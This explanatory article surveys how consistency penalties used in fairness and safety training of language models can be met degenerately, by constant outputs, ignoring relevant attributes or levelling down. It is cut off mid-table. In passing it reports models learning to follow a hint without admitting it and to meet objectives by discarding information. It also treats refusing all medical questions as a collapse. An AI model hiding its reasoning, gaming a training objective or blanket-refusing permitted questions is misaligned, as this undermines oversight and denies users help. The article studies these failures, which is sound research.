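# How models can satisfy consistency penalties by ignoring relevant information

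## What a paired consistency penalty asks for, and how ignoring information can meet it

Consistency training is a family of methods that train a machine-learning model to behave the same way on inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. Developers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with whatever answer the user seems to favour) and jailbreaks (role-play or odd wrapping text that leads a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse). Fairness researchers use the same idea when inputs differ in the sex, race or age of the person described. One advantage, as Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, is that the model supplies its own training targets, so nobody has to write out the right answers. The drawback is that requiring a model to answer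 two inputs alike does not specify what a good answer would be.

If a man and a woman ask a chatbot, in the same words, how to reach a long-term savings goal, they should get the same advice. But suppose a man and a woman of the same age have the same blood test result and each ask how well their kidneys are working. Their answers should differ, because the usual formulas take sex as an input. Both examples are *counterfactual pairs*, meaning two inputs that are the same except for one chosen attribute. Each input is an *arm* of the pair. The savings question is an *invariance-required pair*, because its arms should get the same substantive answer, and the kidney question is a *difference-required pair*.

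Some pairs fit neither description. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ by race (black or white) or gender (female or male), and used an OpenAI model to sort them under a policy the team developed with domain experts. The model labelled 1,737 pairs invariance-required (cooking instructions, for instance) and 379 difference-required. A pair was difference-required if race or gender made one version factually impossible, changed a health or risk assessment, or meant that the answer had to list different people or resources. The remaining 466 were *either-way pairs*, such as advice before a blind date, where the same answer and different answers are both acceptable. Demir and colleagues concede that these labels rest on contestable value judgements.

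### The training objective

In its general form the objective has two parts:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · E[ d( f(x), f(x′) ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, and L_task is the ordinary task loss, which is low when the model does the task well. The inputs x and x′ are the two arms, f is the aspect of the model's behaviour that the developer compares, d measures distance, and E averages over pairs. The weight λ sets how much a difference between the arms adds to the loss. The whole second term is the *consistency penalty*.

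Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) give an early example in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. A classifier for abusive comments rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Their penalty is the absolute difference between the two logits, the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. The logits here are about 3.9 and −3.9, so the difference is about 7.8. It falls to zero if the classifier learns to rate both sentences at 2%, which is right, but also if it rates both at 98%, or both at 50%, which gives a moderator no useful information. The penalty is the same in all three cases, so only the task loss distinguishes them.

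Developers can compare many things, and Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, stress that the choice determines what kind of agreement the training enforces. The coarsest option is to compare final labels, as Khedr and Shoukry (2022) do in *CertiFair*, which requires that any two sufficiently similar people receive the same class. For a language model, a finer option is to compare the probabilities of each next token (a word or piece of a word). Demir and colleagues take the two probability distributions that the model produces under the two prompts, given the same text so far, and average a standard measure of their divergence over the response. This penalises harmless differences, such as a changed pronoun, and can miss large ones. In one pair of prompts about saving, which varied the user's race, a model trained this way had a token-level divergence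 of only about 0.005. Yet its answer to the white user said that race has no bearing on saving, while its answer to the black user kept returning to Black-led institutions and statistics about Black savers.

The comparison can also take place inside the network. Irpan and colleagues penalise the squared distance between internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an output, over the text that both prompts share at the end. By contrast, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compare only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. If a model picks a particular answer in 40% of its responses when the user hints at it, but in 5% when the hint is absent, their formula gives each response that follows the hint a reward of −0.21 and each other response +0.14. They leave the rest of the text free to vary because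 matching whole responses also penalises any mention of the hint, and so can teach a model to follow the hint without admitting it.

A paired consistency penalty can change the model's behaviour on both prompts or on only one. Irpan and colleagues change only one, using the model's earlier behaviour on a clean prompt, without the hint or jailbreak, as a fixed target for its behaviour on the altered prompt. A model that replied to everything with the same sentence would miss those targets, so a fixed target gives some protection against collapse. It gives none against ignoring a relevant detail, because it rewards the model for ignoring whatever was added. When the pair is a man's prompt and a woman's prompt, there is often no clean prompt to take a target from. A symmetric penalty, which lets the model's behaviour on each prompt move towards its behaviour on the other, lacks even the protection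 against collapse.

### Reward models and GRPO

The distance can also be a difference in scores from a *reward model*. This is a separate model, trained on human preferences, that assigns a number to a response. In the usual training method it receives a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula, so adding ten points to every response under one prompt would change nothing. It follows, as Demir and colleagues note, that scores under different prompts need not share a scale. A score of 6 for the man's savings advice and 5 for the woman's may reflect worse advice, or merely a reward model that scores all responses to women a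 point lower.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several responses to one prompt (16 in the experiments of Demir and colleagues). The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 become roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last response more likely and the first less likely, while another term limits how far the model moves from a reference version.

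Ordinary GRPO therefore never compares the responses to the man's prompt with the responses to the woman's, so any pressure towards equal treatment has to come from an added term. And if a model's responses to a prompt have already become equally bland and all score the same, every standardised score is zero, so the reward doesn't push the model back towards useful answers.

### Why no single output can show a violation

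A reviewer who reads only the reply to the woman's savings question might find a short, correct note about budgeting. The reviewer couldn't tell from that note whether the man got the same one or a detailed investment plan, and would have to compare the system's two replies to find any fault.

Computer scientists call a requirement of this type a *hyperproperty*. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system as the set of all its possible executions, called traces. Some requirements, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", apply to each trace separately, so a single bad trace shows that the system violates them. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of traces. The paper's main example is a security policy that the commands of users with high clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Whether one trace is acceptable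 then depends on which other traces the system can produce. If we replace the secret commands with the person's sex, this policy becomes a consistency requirement. In both cases, the surest way to keep the information from affecting the output is never to use it.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement a 2-safety property if two traces are always enough to prove a violation. They show that one can check such a requirement by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as a single system. Khedr and Shoukry do this with neural networks. Their "product network" takes both arms as input and outputs 0 if the two labels agree and 1 if they differ, and a verification program searches for any pair of similar people that produces a 1. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) likewise treats fairness and robustness across all inputs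 as hyperproperties. Chatbots are harder to check because they generate words partly at random, so two replies can differ by chance. Imran and colleagues sample 128 responses per arm during training to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

Clarkson and Schneider also prove that removing traces from a system never breaks a 2-safety requirement that the system already meets. Such a requirement only forbids certain combinations of outputs, so a system can meet it without ever producing a good one. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, and similarly notes that this definition is "agnostic with respect to how good a predictor" is. A model can therefore meet a consistency requirement by losing useful information or quality instead of by treating like cases alike. This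 is *degenerate satisfaction*, and there are three main routes to it.

### Three degenerate routes

The crudest way to ignore information is a *constant policy*, which gives every input the same output. A chatbot follows one, at least within a subject, if it refuses all medical questions or answers each of them with advice to see a doctor. The task loss is supposed to penalise this, but how much it does depends on the task. Suppose a useful model has task loss a and distance D between its arms, while a constant policy has a higher task loss c and no distance. The constant policy then has the lower combined loss whenever λD exceeds c − a, and c − a can be small. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people, for which a classifier that always predicts "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate.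 The difference would be similarly small if a reward model scored cautious boilerplate almost as highly as a specific answer.

*Attribute deletion* is harder to notice. The model uses the rest of the input but ignores the varied attribute everywhere, including where it matters. Garg and colleagues tested a deliberate version, which they call blindness, by replacing every word for an identity group with the same placeholder before the classifier read the comment. Swapping one such word for another then cannot change the output, but the classifier also cannot distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight", although only the former is a common insult. Even with the word deleted, the model may still pick up on other signals associated with the attribute. According to *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023), a predictor that uses no feature the attribute causally influences is sure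 to meet Kusner and colleagues' definition, but in some problems this rules out most or all of the available features.

Both routes produce *over-invariance*, the same answer to two inputs that call for different ones. *Levelling down* closes the gap between two arms by making the better one worse, which does damage even where the answers should match. Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with cases where the loss to one group does nothing to help the other. This can happen with a penalty on reward scores, such as one objective that Demir and colleagues study, which is half the squared difference between the average scores of the two arms. With averages of 7 and 5, the penalty is 2. It falls to zero whenever the averages are equal, whether at 7 or at 5, and its updates lower the higher-scoring arm as well as raising the lower one. The ordinary reward still pushes both arms upward, so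 levelling down is not inevitable.

The table applies all this to the two opening examples. Its penalty column assumes that the penalty covers only invariance-required pairs.

| Behaviour | Consistency penalty | Savings question (answers should match) | Kidney test (answers should differ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Low | Same good advice for both | A correct reading for each |
| Constant policy | Zero | Same refusal or generic text for both | Same non-answer for both |
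| Attribute deletion | Zero | Same good advice for both | Same reading for both, wrong for at least one |
| Levelling down | Low | Better advice cut down to the level of the worse | Readings may still differ, but the more accurate one may get worse |

Every behaviour in the table can produce a low penalty. The savings column distinguishes the constant policy and levelling down from the intended behaviour if someone checks the quality of the advice as well as its consistency, but it cannot distinguish attribute deletion. That requires the kidney test or another pair that requires different answers.

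The problem is worse if the developer applies the penalty to every pair without sorting them. When the distance compares the readings themselves, a model that correctly gives the man and the woman different results is penalised, while a model that ignores sex is not. Comparing reward scores avoids this, since two different readings can both score high, but only if the reward model scores each reading by whether it is right for the person who asked. Restricting the penalty to invariance-required pairs also avoids it, but a model that has learned to ignore sex in thousands of questions about savings and cooking may still ignore it when someone asks about their kidneys.

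## Proofs: what zero difference permits and what it costs

### A two-group example

Suppose a model predicts each patient's risk of a disease and knows only which of two equally large groups the patient belongs to. The true risk is 0.2 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Training minimises the mean squared error plus λ times the squared gap between the two predictions, p_A and p_B. Leaving out the part of the error that no prediction can remove, the loss is

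½(p_A − 0.2)² + ½(p_B − 0.6)² + λ(p_B − p_A)²

The penalty depends only on the gap, so nothing pulls the average of the two predictions away from 0.4, the average of the true risks. If g is the gap, each prediction misses its target by (0.4 − g)/2, and the loss becomes (0.4 − g)²/4 + λg². Setting the derivative to zero gives

g = 0.4 / (1 + 4λ)

| λ | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Gap | Excess error |
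|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.0256 |
| 10 | 0.395 | 0.405 | 0.01 | 0.0381 |
| towards infinity | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.0400 |

If the outcome is either disease or no disease, a model that knows both groups' risks exactly still has a mean squared error of 0.20. Ignoring the group raises the error to 0.24. A developer who looks only at the average error might accept that increase, even though the model now predicts twice the true risk for group A and understates group B's risk by a third.

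This model's only input is the group, so deleting the attribute is the same as predicting a constant. The two differ if the model has a second input. Suppose half of each group has a symptom, and the risks without and with it are 0.1 and 0.3 in group A, and 0.5 and 0.7 in group B. The penalty compares patients who differ in group but not in symptom. As λ grows, the predictions tend to 0.3 for everyone without the symptom and 0.5 for everyone with it, and the excess error again tends to 0.04. Predicting 0.4 for everyone would also bring the penalty to zero, but the excess error would be 0.05. A sound task loss therefore favours attribute deletion over a constant policy, however strong the penalty is.

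Full collapse needs a weak or missing task signal. If we multiply the task loss by a weight w, the constant policy's disadvantage becomes 0.01w. At w = 0 it disappears, and predicting 0, 0.4 or 1 for every patient gives the same loss. The earlier condition, λD > c − a, only ensures that a constant policy beats a useful model. For full collapse, the constant policy must also beat a model that drops only the attribute. It can't do this at the minimum of the loss if using something else in the input lowers the task loss.

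If group B makes up only 10% of patients, a very strong penalty pulls both groups' predictions to 0.24. The excess error is then 0.1296 for group B and 0.0016 for group A, but the average is only 0.0144 because a smaller group's losses have less weight in the average.

### How general the cost is

The figure of 0.04 doesn't depend on the training method. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a minimum error for any model whose output must stay the same under some change to the input, without assuming anything about causes. For numerical predictions, the minimum depends on how much the right answer varies within each set of inputs that the model has to treat alike. The variance of 0.2 and 0.6, equally weighted, is 0.04. For labels, such a model makes the fewest errors by giving each set its most common correct label, and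 it is wrong about the rest. The paper's example is a classifier of handwritten digits that ignores 180-degree rotations. This doesn't reduce its accuracy on 0 and 8, but it can't distinguish 6 from 9. Likewise, if the two arms of a difference-required pair are equally common and have different correct labels, a model that gives both arms the same label is wrong for at least half of the people concerned.

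Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive the same number from Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness. They prove that the most accurate predictor meeting this definition averages the best unconstrained predictions for the person and for their counterfactual version, weighting each by its group's share of the population. Compared with the best unconstrained predictor, this raises expected squared error by the variance of the attribute times the average squared difference in expected outcome between the two versions. The increase is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 with two equal groups and 0.09 × 0.16 = 0.0144 with a 10% minority.

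These results measure error against the outcomes in the data, which may be skewed. If both groups had a true risk of 0.4, and the gap arose only because sick members of group B were more likely to enter the dataset, then predicting 0.4 for everyone would be correct. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that under certain kinds of selection bias, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor for the unbiased population. It offers no comparably simple conditions for data with mismeasured outcomes. The excess error is therefore a drawback only if the developer has reason to think the difference between the groups is real.

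### When exact fairness requires a lottery

Changing a person's race in a causal model also changes whatever race has affected, such as schooling and test scores, whereas changing one word in a prompt leaves the other words alone. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows that requiring exact invariance to such causal changes can leave a constant policy as the only option.

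Their running example is college admissions. The college sees each applicant's race and test score, together called X, and makes a decision D. *Counterfactual fairness* holds when

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

where D(a′) is the decision the applicant would have received had their race been a′. In words, among applicants with the same race and score, the share the college admits must equal the share it would admit if their race, and everything that follows from it, had been different. *Path-specific fairness* imposes the same requirement only along causal routes that someone has judged illegitimate. A college might accept that race affects admission through academic preparation, for instance, but object to an effect through test scores that reflect access to coaching.

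Nilforoshan and colleagues simulate 100,000 applicants, a third of them from a target group with fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect academic preparation, both affect the test score, and preparation affects the chance of graduating. Under their equations, scores average about 51 in the target group and 60 in the other. The college can admit half the applicants. The value of admitting someone is their probability of graduating, plus a bonus of ¼ if they belong to the target group. The researchers compute the most valuable policy that satisfies each definition of fairness. Under both counterfactual and path-specific fairness, that policy admits every applicant with a probability of 50%, whatever their score or race.

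Such a lottery is *strongly Pareto dominated*, which means that there is another policy within the same budget that every decision-maker under consideration would prefer. These decision-makers all want admitted students to graduate and differ only in the size of the bonus, which may be zero. If the college instead admitted the top-scoring half of each group, it would take as many target-group students as the lottery does, and more of its students would graduate. If it then lowered the cut-off a little for the target group and raised it for the other, it would have both more target-group students and more graduates than under the lottery.

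Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is a technical term here, which extends to infinite-dimensional spaces the idea that a randomly thrown dart has no chance of hitting one exact point. A policy can avoid being dominated only if it sets a cut-off for each group and admits everyone above it. The fairness definitions impose more conditions than there are cut-offs to adjust, so the remaining conditions can hold only by coincidence, and a slight shift in the population would break them. The theorem assumes that the value of admitting different applicants is spread out smoothly. If many applicants have exactly the same value, the college can treat them differently from one another to meet the extra conditions, and the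 paper gives a case where this works for a related definition of fairness.

Pareto dominance establishes that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is. It also depends on which decision-makers' preferences we count. The class in the theorem excludes anyone who values equal treatment for its own sake and would accept fewer graduates and less diversity to get it, so the theorem gives them no reason to prefer the dominating policy.

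For everyone else, an alternative is to change the policy's objective instead of restricting the policy. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2026) does this in a separate simulation with 100,000 applicants and 50,000 places. A small adjustment in favour of the minority group raised its admissions from 11,057 to 13,114, while the total number of graduates fell only from 25,670 to 25,573. Test scores and résumés still counted for every applicant.

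### The proof, step by step

The lottery in the simulation is an instance of Theorem 2. Let d(x) be the probability of admission for an applicant whose race and score are x. When the definition of path-specific fairness conditions on everything the college observes, it requires that

d(x) = Σ d(x′) · Pr(x′ | x)

The sum runs over the scores x′ that the applicant might have had as a member of the other group, and Pr(x′ | x) is the probability of each. So an applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance they would have had in the other group, weighted by these probabilities. With two groups and a finite number of possible scores, the rest of the argument takes four steps.

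1. Find the applicants with the best chance of admission. Suppose they are majority applicants who scored 75, and that their chance is 90%.
2. The average chance of their possible counterparts in the target group must then be 90% too. Nobody's chance is above 90%, so a single counterpart with a lower chance would drag the average down. Every possible counterpart therefore has a chance of exactly 90%.
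3. Assume that a majority applicant who scored 75 could have had any score at all had their race been different. Their possible counterparts then cover every score in the target group, so everyone in the target group has a chance of 90%.
4. Now take any other majority applicant, even the one with the lowest score. All of their possible counterparts are in the target group, where everyone's chance is 90%, so their own chance is 90% as well.

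Every applicant ends up with the same chance of admission. The college has room for only half of them, so that chance can be at most 50%.

In its general form, the theorem lets decisions depend on traits that the attribute doesn't affect. If the simulation also recorded each applicant's age, and age had no causal connection with race, the college could admit people by age, but still not by test score. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves a similar result using a different argument. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function stays the same when the attribute changes only if it uses nothing the attribute affects. If the attribute affects every available input, the function must be constant.

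### Where the lottery result stops

Step 3 of the proof requires broad support, meaning that changing an applicant's race could lead to any score in the other group. The assumption fails if changing race shifts every score by the same amount. In the simulation, a single term prevents this, the product of opportunities and preparation in the test score. Because of that term, changing race along the test-score route moves an applicant's score by four points plus their level of preparation, which the college can't observe. Without it, every score would move by exactly four points, and the college could satisfy path-specific fairness by setting the target group's cut-off four points lower. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect constant shifts to be rare in practice.

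Jørgensen and colleagues show that a small change can remove the exception. In one of their examples, a grade equals ability plus a fixed bias that depends on the group. Subtracting the bias recovers the applicant's ability, which would be the same in either group, so the college can admit on corrected grades. They then add random noise to the grades, with a separate noise term for each group. Using a version of the proof for continuous scores, they show that a counterfactually fair policy must now ignore grades altogether. This holds even if the two noise terms are almost perfectly correlated and the correction would still be nearly right for almost everyone. The lottery results from requiring exact equality. A penalty with a finite weight would allow small differences, as it did in the two-group example at λ = 1.

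The averaging rule of Zhou and colleagues produces a counterfactually fair predictor that is usually not constant. This does not contradict the results above, because Zhou and colleagues assume that each person has exactly one counterpart in the other group, so each person's prediction only has to match that counterpart's. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) also produces predictions that vary between people. In its example about students, the best fair prediction is the average grade, across groups, of students with the same rank.

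Exact consistency over text swaps permits a constant policy but does not force one. When a developer replaces "man" with "woman" and holds the rest of the prompt fixed, each prompt has one counterpart. If we run the proof on such pairs, step 2 shows that the prompt with the highest value has the same value as its counterpart, but the proof can't extend that equality to other prompts. No swap links a prompt about savings to a prompt about kidneys, so the model can still answer them differently.

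A consistency penalty forces attribute deletion if it covers every pair and reaches zero, because swapping the attribute then never changes the aspect of behaviour that the penalty compares. If the penalty covers only the pairs that require invariance, it forces deletion only on those pairs.

A developer who builds more elaborate pairs could still run into the lottery result. Suppose that, instead of swapping one word, the developer rewrote the job, income and medical history in the prompt to reflect what else might be different if the user had been of the other sex. If any rewritten history were possible, each prompt would have counterparts across the whole range of prompts, and requiring equal average behaviour across all of them would restore the conditions of Theorem 2. Pairs that look more realistic can therefore impose a much stricter requirement.

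### Equal rates between groups

Many fairness methods compare groups instead of pairs. *Demographic parity*, a common criterion, requires a classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in both groups. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their actual rates of positive cases. If those actual rates are 0.2 and 0.6, the error rates add up to at least 0.4, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.2 or more.

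Suppose the classifier gives a positive prediction to a share q of each group. Its error rate in a group can't be smaller than the distance between q and the group's true rate, because every surplus or missing positive is a mistake. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |q − 0.2| + |q − 0.6|, which is never less than 0.4. This limit holds even for a classifier that could identify every sick patient. If it flagged 40% of each group, it would have to flag healthy people in group A and miss sick people in group B. If the classifier's positive rates for the two groups differ by some amount, the minimum falls by that amount, so approximate parity requires fewer errors.

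This 0.4 is a sum of error rates, so it is not comparable with the squared error of 0.04 in the two-group example. The condition also differs, because a model that ignores the word "woman" can still give men and women positive predictions at different rates if they differ in what else they mention. Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to a paired penalty only where the rest of the input looks the same in both groups, as it does when the group is the model's only input.

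Zhao and Gordon also trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. A second network predicted each person's sex from the first network's internal features, and the training penalised the first network when that prediction was correct. Without the penalty, the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 18.9 percentage points, and the first network was wrong about 15.7% of people. A penalty weight of 5 cut the difference to 3.2 points and raised the error to 16.6%. Raising the weight to 50 cut the difference only to 2.8 points but raised the error to 20.1%.

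Always predicting the lower income would have been wrong for about 25% of people, so the strongest penalty removed roughly half of the network's advantage over that constant prediction. The theorem doesn't explain the loss, because it only requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 0.197 under exact parity, and they already added up to 0.275 with no penalty. More likely, the network discarded useful information that correlated with sex, such as occupation. A penalty on paired inputs would not have discouraged the network from using that information.

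Equal rates also don't guarantee that individual decisions would stay the same if the applicant's sex were swapped. For example, a lender might approve only men from the north and women from the south. If half the applicants of each sex come from each region, the lender approves half of each sex, so approval is statistically independent of sex. Yet changing only an applicant's sex would reverse the decision in every case.

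An auditor who also knew where the applicants lived would catch this lender, but Fawkes and Evans prove that no collection of such checks is enough in general. In their simplest example, the attribute and the output are each either 0 or 1, and unseen factors determine which of four rules applies to each case: always output 0, always output 1, copy the attribute, or reverse it. Suppose the output is 1 half of the time for both values of the attribute. This would happen if half of all cases followed "always output 0" and half followed "always output 1", so that the attribute never mattered, but also if half copied the attribute and half reversed it, so that it always mattered. Any mixture of these two scenarios would also produce the same data.

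Invariance still requires independence, so a model can't be invariant if its output depends on the attribute after suitable adjustment for other variables. But Fawkes and Evans show that passing every test of this independence puts no lower limit on how often the output would stay the same after a swap, even when the output is binary. The problem arises because each person appears in ordinary data under only one value of the attribute. A language model's developer can avoid it for text swaps by running both versions of a prompt and comparing the answers.

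## Training experiments on collapse and levelling down

In the two-group example, even a very strong penalty left the average prediction at the correct 0.4, because the task loss still compared predictions with real outcomes. Some training methods reward a model for agreeing with itself without ever comparing its answers with correct ones, so researchers need another way to rule out agreement that comes from ignoring relevant information.

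### Agreement without a correct answer

*Contrast-consistent search* is an early example. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to find out what a language model internally represents as true, without using any labelled examples. They take a yes-or-no question, add "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and run both through the model. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, then gives each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, they should add up to 1, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. The consistency loss is therefore

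(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every input gets zero on this loss without learning anything. To prevent that, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |

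The probe that always gives 0.5 now has the highest total. But a probe that is right about every question has the same loss as one that is wrong about every question, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any feature that divides questions into two classes can give a perfect loss. In one experiment, they ended each film review with a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", and asked whether the review was positive. A probe could give the "positive" answer a probability of 1 and the "negative" answer 0 whenever the review ended in "Banana", and do the reverse whenever it ended in "Shed". These probabilities would be consistent and confident, but they wouldn't depend on the review's sentiment. Probes trained on these reviews often tracked the random word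 instead of the sentiment. The confidence term rules out one uninformative answer, but it can't make the probe use the relevant information.

A recent method had a similar problem. A *process reward model* checks a solution to a maths problem step by step, and developers usually train it on solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead of those people. They give the language model about 13 solutions in a row, each with a proposed position for the first mistake, and measure the probability it assigns to the resulting "correct" and "incorrect" labels. The process reward model then learns to propose positions that score well.

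The language model reads each solution after the previous ones and their labels, so it tends to assign higher probability to labels that continue a pattern. As a result, two labelings scored highly whatever the solutions contained. One marked the first step of every solution as wrong, and the other marked every solution as free of mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues subtract a penalty when these two kinds of label together make up more than about 75% of a batch, with longer solutions counting slightly more. The penalty is zero below that threshold, so it hardly affects a batch in which many solutions are correct.

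They also reward the model for keeping some probability on several positions. With a low weight on this term, the model became almost certain of its labels by step 400. That run also had the highest agreement score of the three, which the paper treats as a warning that the model may have overfitted to quirks of the scoring. With a high weight, the model spread its probability almost evenly and learned little. On problems with human labels, the model trained with the middle weight scored 8 to 14 points higher than the same language model judging one solution at a time, on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions.

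That comparison with human labels shows that the method learned to find mistakes, which the agreement score alone could not show. The correction covers only the two labelings that the researchers had noticed, so it would not apply if a model marked the second step of every solution as wrong.

### Collapse in image models

Researchers who train image networks without labels have studied this problem for longer. They give the network two altered copies of a photograph, perhaps with different crops and shifted colours, and train it to produce similar outputs for both. The network is meant to learn what the photograph shows, but it could also match the two outputs by giving every photograph the same output. This failure is called *representation collapse* and is the equivalent of a constant policy.

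*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) demonstrates collapse. Its method, SimSiam, moves the network's output for one copy of an image towards the output for another copy, using an operation called a *stop-gradient* to hold the second output fixed. With the stop-gradient, a simple classifier that used the network's outputs correctly recognised 67.7% of test images from 1,000 categories. Without it, the training loss quickly fell to its minimum, the outputs became constant and accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance. A constant output is still a perfect solution with the stop-gradient in place, but training no longer reaches it. SimSiam also collapsed without the small extra network it uses on one side of the comparison.

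Another remedy is to penalize constant outputs. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) represents each photograph as a list of numbers and increases the loss if the standard deviation at any position in the list, measured across a batch of photographs, falls below 1. A separate term discourages different positions in the list from carrying the same information.

This rules out a constant output, but the network can still ignore a single attribute. For example, a batch of flower photographs might be half yellow and half red, with equal numbers of round and pointed petals in each colour. If one number in the output is +1 for round petals and −1 for pointed ones, its standard deviation is 1, which meets the floor even though the number doesn't depend on colour. Other numbers in the output can record the leaves or the background. Training shifts the colours of each photograph and penalises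 any resulting change in the output, so recording colour in any of these numbers would increase the loss.

Ignoring colour helps a network recognise a car under different lighting, but it hurts if the task is to distinguish flower species that differ mainly in colour. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) make this point in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, and they address it by giving the network several separate outputs. One output ignores every kind of alteration, while each of the others stays sensitive to one kind, such as a change of colour or a rotation. A later task can then use whichever information it needs.

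If a developer required a chatbot's answers to vary across prompts, the chatbot could likewise comply by answering savings questions differently from kidney questions. It could still give men and women with the same blood test result the same reading.

### How a symmetric penalty levels down

A stop-gradient can also protect the better of two arms. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, use a stop-gradient to train a model to refuse a harmful request however the user words it. They pair an *anchor*, a prompt in a format that a program can mark reliably, such as multiple choice, with an open-ended prompt about the same request or problem. A judge model scores the open-ended responses, less reliably. Models tend to do better on the anchors.

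Let R_a be the model's *risk* on the anchor and R_o its risk on the open-ended prompt, where risk means the average reward with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. A standard symmetric penalty, taken from a method called V-REx, is the variance of the two risks:

¼(R_a − R_o)²

Suppose R_a is 0.1 and R_o is 0.5, and training can adjust each freely. The slope of the penalty is −0.2 with respect to R_a and +0.2 with respect to R_o, so gradient descent raises R_a and lowers R_o at the same rate until both reach 0.3. The open-ended answers have improved, but the anchor's risk has tripled.

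*Anchor Invariance Regularization* (AIR), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the penalty with

(R_o − sg[R_a])²

Here sg is the stop-gradient, which treats R_a as a constant, so the penalty now has no gradient with respect to R_a. R_a stays at 0.1, and R_o falls to 0.1.

In practice, the ordinary reward also lowers both risks. The full symmetric objective is the average of the two risks plus λ times the variance, and its slope with respect to R_a is ½ − 0.2λ at the starting point. Training therefore still improves the anchor when λ is below 2.5, though more slowly, and makes it worse when λ is above 2.5. This matches a theorem in the paper, which gives the threshold as 1 divided by the gap between the risks.

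How long the damage lasts depends on whether the worse arm can improve. If both risks can fall and λ is 10, the anchor's risk rises from 0.10 to about 0.18, then falls again once the gap has shrunk to 0.1. But if the open-ended risk is stuck at 0.5, perhaps because the judge's scores are too noisy to learn from, the objective is lowest when the anchor's risk, R_a, is 0.5 − 1/λ. At λ = 10, the anchor's risk therefore stays at 0.4, without any improvement in the open-ended answers.

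AIR doesn't guarantee that the anchor keeps its quality either. The same network answers both prompts, so an update meant for one can affect the other. The paper's proof shows only that the penalty itself no longer pushes the anchor's risk up.

### What happened when researchers trained with AIR

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on a mixture of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school maths problems. They used GRPO with three responses per prompt for 3,000 steps. Another copy of the model scored the open-ended answers during training, and GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored those in the final evaluation. They trained the comparison models on the same groups of prompts, with either no penalty or the symmetric one.

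The main measure is *group accuracy*, the percentage of groups in which the model gets every version of the prompt right. A model can't raise it by being consistently wrong. The researchers measured it on prompts made the same way as the training prompts and on new prompts made with different models and methods.

| Training | Safety | Moral | Maths | Safety (new) | Moral (new) | Maths (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
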